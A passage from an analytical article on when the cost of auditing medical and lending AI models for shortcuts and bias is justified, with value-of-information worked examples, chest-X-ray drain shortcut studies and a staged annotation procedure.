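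Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of data that EU privacy law protects most strictly. Under the Omnibus, developers may use such data to detect and correct bias only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must not let other parties access the data, which could make an outside audit difficult. After deleting the data, a developer may have to collect the group labels again for a later audit.

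Guessing people's groups from names or addresses would probably make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from one group and 50% from another group of the same size. If the guesses are right 80% of the time and the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured approval rates are 66% and 54%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

Outcome labels are missing for a different reason. Suppose a lender follows a model's advice on 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 570 of those borrowers repay. Nobody knows whether the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. The model was right in 57% of the 1,000 cases if all of them would have, and in 97% if none would have. An expert who read the 400 applications could only add a second set of predictions.

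The lender could instead approve a random 100 of the 400. This would be enough to estimate the repayment rate among rejected applicants to within about 10 percentage points, and the model's overall accuracy to within about 4. The main cost would be the money lost on bad loans rather than annotators' time. An employer could likewise hire some rejected candidates at random, but few employers are likely to agree.

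The Omnibus also lets developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI, process these protected data for bias checks under the same conditions. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences. The text states that this permission creates no duty to carry out the checks.

### Rules about explanations

Some rules deal with explanations. In its draft advice, the FDA asks companies to describe any heat maps that users can switch on, and to explain in the labelling any visualisations that add context to the model's output. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that income was the main factor. The Act doesn't require anyone to test whether income really drove the model's score, or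 to compare the model's evidence with what a human loan officer would have used.

The developer of the skin-lesion classifier that learned to rely on coloured patches could therefore follow the FDA's draft advice on reference standards by using biopsy results, without any outlines. Testing the classifier at three clinics that don't use the patches might have shown low specificity. But the classifier trained without the patches did almost as badly on images without them, so low specificity alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

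## When is the cost justified?

An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change what someone does. The value of its annotations is the improvement they are expected to make to the decision they inform. If a hospital would use a skin-lesion classifier regardless of what an audit using dermatologists' outlines of lesions showed, the outlines are worth nothing for that decision.

### A worked example

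Suppose a company must decide whether to release a skin-lesion classifier (the amounts here are invented). The company would gain $500,000 from the release if the classifier is sound, but would lose $3 million through missed cancers, compensation and a recall if it relies on a shortcut. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

Without an audit, the expected value of releasing the classifier is 0.8 × $500,000 − 0.2 × $3 million = −$200,000. Not releasing it is worth zero, so the company does better by not releasing it.

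With perfect information, the company would release the classifier only if it was sound. That is worth 0.8 × $500,000 = $400,000, so no audit can be worth more.

Real audits make mistakes. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a shortcut.

| | Classifier is sound | Classifier relies on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the audit | 72% | 2% |
| Fails the audit | 8% | 18% |

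If the company releases the classifier only if it passes the audit, the expected value is 0.72 × $500,000 − 0.02 × $3 million = $300,000. Without the audit, the expected value is zero, so the audit is worth $300,000, or 15 times the $20,000 it costs to have three dermatologists outline 400 images.

If the chance of a shortcut is only 1%, releasing the classifier without an audit is worth $465,000. If the classifier fails the audit, that chance rises to only about 8%, because false alarms are 11 times as common as real detections. Releasing it would still be worth about $208,000 on average, so the same audit is worth nothing here because the company would release the classifier whatever the result.

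| Chance of a shortcut | Best choice without an audit | Value of perfect information | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $30,000 | $0 |
| 5% | Release | $150,000 | $87,500 |
| 20% | Don't release | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 40% | Don't release | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 70% | Don't release | $150,000 | $0 |

At 70%, by contrast, even a classifier that passes has a 21% chance of relying on a shortcut, which is too high for the company to release it.

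A rough guess at the chance of a shortcut is often enough to decide whether an audit is worth its cost. In this example, the audit is worth more than $20,000 if that chance is anywhere between about 2.5% and 57%.

The audit's accuracy matters more. At a 20% chance of a shortcut, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000, and an audit that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. An accuracy of 90% is probably optimistic for an alignment score, because saliency maps can be unreliable.

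A failed audit can also lead to further tests instead of an immediate decision. In the 1% case, if a conclusive follow-up test settled every failure, the audit and follow-up together would be worth $27,000. That would just cover the cost of the outlines if the follow-up was cheap, such as pasting coloured patches into existing photographs.

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, describe an accurate audit that was mostly not worth running. They used models to rank candidate crystals and sent the most promising ones on to compute-intensive physics simulations. To check the rankings, they ran ten simulations in each chemical family. This check caught about 85% of the unreliable rankings and wrongly flagged about 1% of the reliable ones.

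But only one of the 15 families in their main test had an unreliable ranking, and Sevi and Laulainen had to run the check in all 15. With a goal of finding 90% of the promising crystals, the audit increased the number of simulations for all three ranking models. With a goal of 95%, it saved simulations on average for two of the models, but the saving disappeared when they required the procedure to reach the goal reliably.

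### What changes the answer

A larger potential loss can raise or lower the value of an audit, so knowing that a task is critical is not enough to justify one. In the 1% case, if a shortcut would lose $30 million instead of $3 million, the audit's value rises from nothing to about $220,000, because the company would act on a failure. With a 20% chance of a shortcut, the same change reduces the audit's value from $300,000 to nothing. Even after a pass, there would be a 2.7% chance of losing $30 million, which is too much to risk for a gain of $500,000. The company would need a more accurate audit or a safer way to introduce the classifier.

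The company's own loss may be much smaller than the total harm. For example, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend is more likely to harm the accused than its buyers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which gives this example, concludes that AI companies are likely to spend too little on preventing such harms.

A company's own budget is a poor guide to how much auditing is worthwhile, because it leaves out harm to others. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) calculates the total expected damage from a security breach as (1 + e) × p × L, where p is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's loss and e is the outsiders' loss as a multiple of the firm's. Suppose a shortcut in the skin-lesion classifier would cost the company $3 million and cause patients harm worth another $27 million, so e is 9. If the chance of a shortcut is 1%, the audit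 is worth nothing to the company but about $220,000 once the patients' losses are counted. A full calculation would also include the benefit to patients of a sound classifier.

An audit is usually less valuable when the release can be reversed. If the company could withdraw a faulty classifier after losing $750,000, releasing it without an audit would be worth $250,000 even with a 20% chance that it relies on a shortcut. The audit would add only $95,000. But this assumes that someone notices the fault early. A missed melanoma may not come to light for months, and withdrawing the software wouldn't undo the delay in treatment.

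An audit is easier to justify for a widely used model, because outlining 400 images costs the same for one clinic as for a national health service. If one clinic's gains and losses were a twentieth of those in the example, the audit would be worth $15,000, less than its $20,000 cost. Reusing the outlines for four versions of the classifier could make it worthwhile by lowering the cost to $5,000 per audit, although repeated use makes the outlines a weaker test.

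### The calculation for clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have applied value-of-information methods to models that predict a patient's risk. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a large trial of heart-attack treatments. The model predicts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days, and doctors could treat patients more aggressively if their predicted risk was at least 2%. Choosing that threshold implies that it is worth treating 49 patients who would have survived anyway in order to treat one who would otherwise die.

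With results from only 500 American patients, the researchers couldn't be sure that using the model was better than treating everyone. They estimated the value of a larger study in four steps:

1. Draw plausible true values for the death rate and for the model's sensitivity and specificity, based on the 500 patients.
2. Simulate a new study of a given size from those values.
3. Choose the strategy that looks best after combining the old and new data, and record how good it really is.
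4. Repeat this a million times, and compare the average with the result of deciding now.

About 800,000 people have heart attacks in the United States each year. If the decision applied to all of them, perfect information would be worth as much as correctly identifying 1,004 more patients a year who were going to die, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. A study of 1,000 patients would provide the equivalent of 806 of those. Recruiting more patients could add at most another 198, with little left to gain beyond 4,000 patients.

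The value of more data also depended on the predicted risk at which doctors would treat a patient. At a threshold of 5% or 10%, more data was worth nothing, apparently because the model was already clearly the best choice.

These estimates are sensitive to assumptions. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also used 500 patients from the trial, with the same death rate, but valued perfect information at 400 patients a year instead of 1,004. The later analysis added a mild starting assumption about sensitivity and specificity. This lowered the model's estimated sensitivity from about 95% to 93% and nearly erased its lead over treating everyone, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible assumptions before relying on it.

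In their later work on sample sizes, Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose choosing the N that maximises

net value = (number of decisions × value of the sample per decision) − (cost per patient × N).

They didn't apply this rule to their COVID-19 example, because it requires expressing patients' benefits and the effort of recruiting them in the same units. A company that measures its gains in dollars can do this more easily. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) does it for the choice of language model on 150 software-management tasks. Using the available estimates of success to choose a model for each task cost $70,625 in total, only about $1,000 less than using the best single model for every task. Better information about which model would succeed was worth roughly another $35,000.

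An auditor who uses outlines also has to estimate how much each additional outline improves the audit's accuracy. The test with a planted blue dot can help.

### Chest drains in X-rays

Labels for a suspected shortcut changed the assessment of a well-known chest X-ray model. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without.

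A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. They then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly measured the network's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital that wanted software to find untreated cases would have had good reason to reject this network.

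The labels were probably cheap, because each required only a yes or no. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) later used a radiologist's drain labels for 1,592 images from the same collection. At an assumed 15 seconds per label and $200 an hour, labeling that many images would cost about $1,330.

Patients with drains may have larger, more obvious pneumothoraces, so a gap in AUC alone doesn't prove that the network used the drains. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, addressed this by recording both the size of the pneumothorax and the presence of tubes in 3,062 X-rays. Even when pneumothoraces were similar in size, tubes helped the established network detect them. The researchers also gave one of their own algorithms a harder test, comparing patients who had a pneumothorax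 but no tubes with patients who had tubes but no pneumothorax. It could no longer tell the two groups apart.

*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports that its model's performance stayed about the same on X-rays without chest tubes, while the AUC of the other models it tested fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. A hospital with tube labels could therefore choose a different model instead of giving up on the software.

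Later researchers reused and extended the labels. Cheplygina and colleagues had two people without medical training label drains in 3,709 more images, all from patients with a pneumothorax. Both were certain and gave the same answer for 3,543 of the images. A detector trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.90 when tested against a radiologist's held-out labels. Recognising a drain is easier than diagnosing the disease, so labelling a shortcut may not require a specialist. But Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

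Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used these labels to test a newer model and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. The smaller gap doesn't show that the newer model relies less on drains, because their group with drains also included patients without a pneumothorax. Everyone in that group had a drain, so detecting drains wouldn't help a model tell which of them had a pneumothorax.

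Software had produced the drain labels for the patients without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five unusual images from their datasets and found that the software had missed visible drains in three of them. Five images are too few to estimate the error rate, but these mistakes are a good reason to check machine-made labels before reusing them in an audit.

### Other ways to spend the money

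An auditor with $20,000 could follow patients' outcomes instead. Suppose finding biopsy results and later diagnoses costs $50 per patient, so the budget covers 400. If 2% of them have melanoma, the auditor will have only eight cancers to study. Even if the classifier detected all eight, its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. Follow-up is much better value when records already contain the outcomes, because the auditor can select hundreds of past cancers. Follow-up measures harm more directly than an alignment score does, but it may not reveal the cause.

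A silent trial runs the model in real clinics without showing its output to doctors. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in a hospital, where researchers reviewed the AI's results afterwards. A silent trial of the skin-lesion classifier in clinics with different cameras and habits could expose a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for, provided the clinics differed in whatever the shortcut relied on.

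*AI as an intervention* recommends running silent trials before randomised trials. Randomised trials are expensive, but they can show whether the software improves patients' health. Silent trials can't show this because doctors never act on the results. They also have no standard method, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals test and oversee AI.

Monitoring after release can reveal problems that no test set contained, such as a new camera or a change in how clinics photograph lesions. However, the same review found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire models in practice. A company that plans to save money on auditing by quickly withdrawing a faulty classifier should first establish who will notice the fault and how.

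A simpler model may make the audit less necessary. Suppose the company could instead release a classifier that sees only the cropped lesion, so it can't use rulers or patches outside the crop. The company would gain $350,000 from this classifier, compared with $500,000 from the original, because the surrounding skin sometimes contains useful information. Auditing the original classifier would then be worth only $41,000, down from $300,000. That is still more than the audit's $20,000 cost, but a slightly less accurate audit would not be worth buying. The simpler classifier also needs some testing, because cropping can't remove a shortcut inside the lesion or in the colour of the whole photograph.

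The skin-lesion audit should start with existing outcomes and edited images, which are cheaper than new outlines. Outlines are more useful when the classifier's errors have no obvious cause, or when its accuracy is high but the auditor suspects that the test data share a shortcut with the training data. A silent trial is a better use of the money when the main worry is that new clinics will be different.

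### Should anyone annotate the whole dataset?

Annotating a whole dataset in detail can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model whose test set had labels for the location and appearance of all 643 fractures. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but it was 91.1% for one uncommon location and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so a small random sample might have contained too few of them to reveal the difference.

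Annotations can also help repair a model. One algorithm that Rueckel and colleagues tested was trained with outlines for about half of its pneumothorax training cases. Its AUC was 0.767 for cases with tubes and 0.601 for those without. A later version, trained with outlines for every pneumothorax case (nearly 4,000), scored 0.892 and 0.831. The gap fell from 0.166 to 0.061, although some of the improvement may have come from adding X-rays from more hospitals.

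Cost is the strongest argument against annotating everything. Outlining 20,000 skin photographs once, at $16.67 each, would cost about $333,000. In the worked example, improving the audit from 90% to 100% accuracy is worth at most $100,000. Even a critical decision wouldn't justify those outlines unless they had another use.

Complete annotation can also miss a problem because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, exhaustive labels cover only the categories that someone thought to include, and new treatments can make those categories obsolete. They found the chest-drain problem by reviewing errors, before anyone had labelled the drains. A simple clustering program could have pointed them to the same problem. It grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal activity, and drains were present in 17% of cases in a high-error group but 84% in a low-error group. The program failed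 to separate the important groups in another dataset, so it can't replace human review.

For a single release decision, a random sample will therefore usually be enough, and Boggust and colleagues' suggestion to annotate entire datasets before a critical deployment is too broad. Full annotation makes sense when a test set needs only cheap yes-or-no labels, when every affected example must be found and corrected, or when many developers will use a public dataset. If ten companies faced the same decision as in the example, a perfect audit could be worth up to $1 million more to them in total than the 90% audit, enough to pay for one outline per photograph.

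### A procedure with stopping points

An auditor can avoid committing the whole budget at the start by buying annotations in stages. For the skin-lesion classifier, the stages could be:

1. Write down the decision, the likely gains and losses for the company and for patients, and a plausible range for the chance of a shortcut. Stop if no audit result would change the decision.
2. Use existing data. Compare accuracy across clinics and groups of patients, review the classifier's errors and 20 random images, and cluster the saliency maps. Add yes-or-no labels for any suspected shortcut, then paste it into some images and remove it from others. If the classifier depends on it enough to make release unwise, stop auditing and repair or reject the classifier.
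3. Plant a known shortcut in a copy of the classifier and test whether the alignment score detects it on photographs that already have outlines. If it doesn't, don't buy outlines for that score. Try another saliency method, or spend the money on a silent trial.
4. Have dermatologists outline 30 random photographs, for about $500. Use the results to update the estimates of time, cost and sample size. Stop if the audit would now cost more than it is worth.
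5. Extend the sample to 96 outlines, for a total of about $1,600, and then to 600, for about $10,000, if the decision is still unclear. Before each extension, work out which results are plausible and what the company would do after each one. Stop if it would do the same thing in every case, or if the next batch would cost more than the expected improvement in the decision. An auditor who plans to publish a confidence interval should fix the batch sizes and stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the classifier seem better than it is.
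6. Outline the remaining photographs only if someone needs to find every affected image, or if enough other users will share the cost.
7. If the classifier passes, run it silently in clinics that supplied none of the training data, then release it gradually, with a written condition for withdrawing it. Buy more outlines only if the classifier, the cameras or the patients change, or if monitoring reveals a failure that existing data can't explain.
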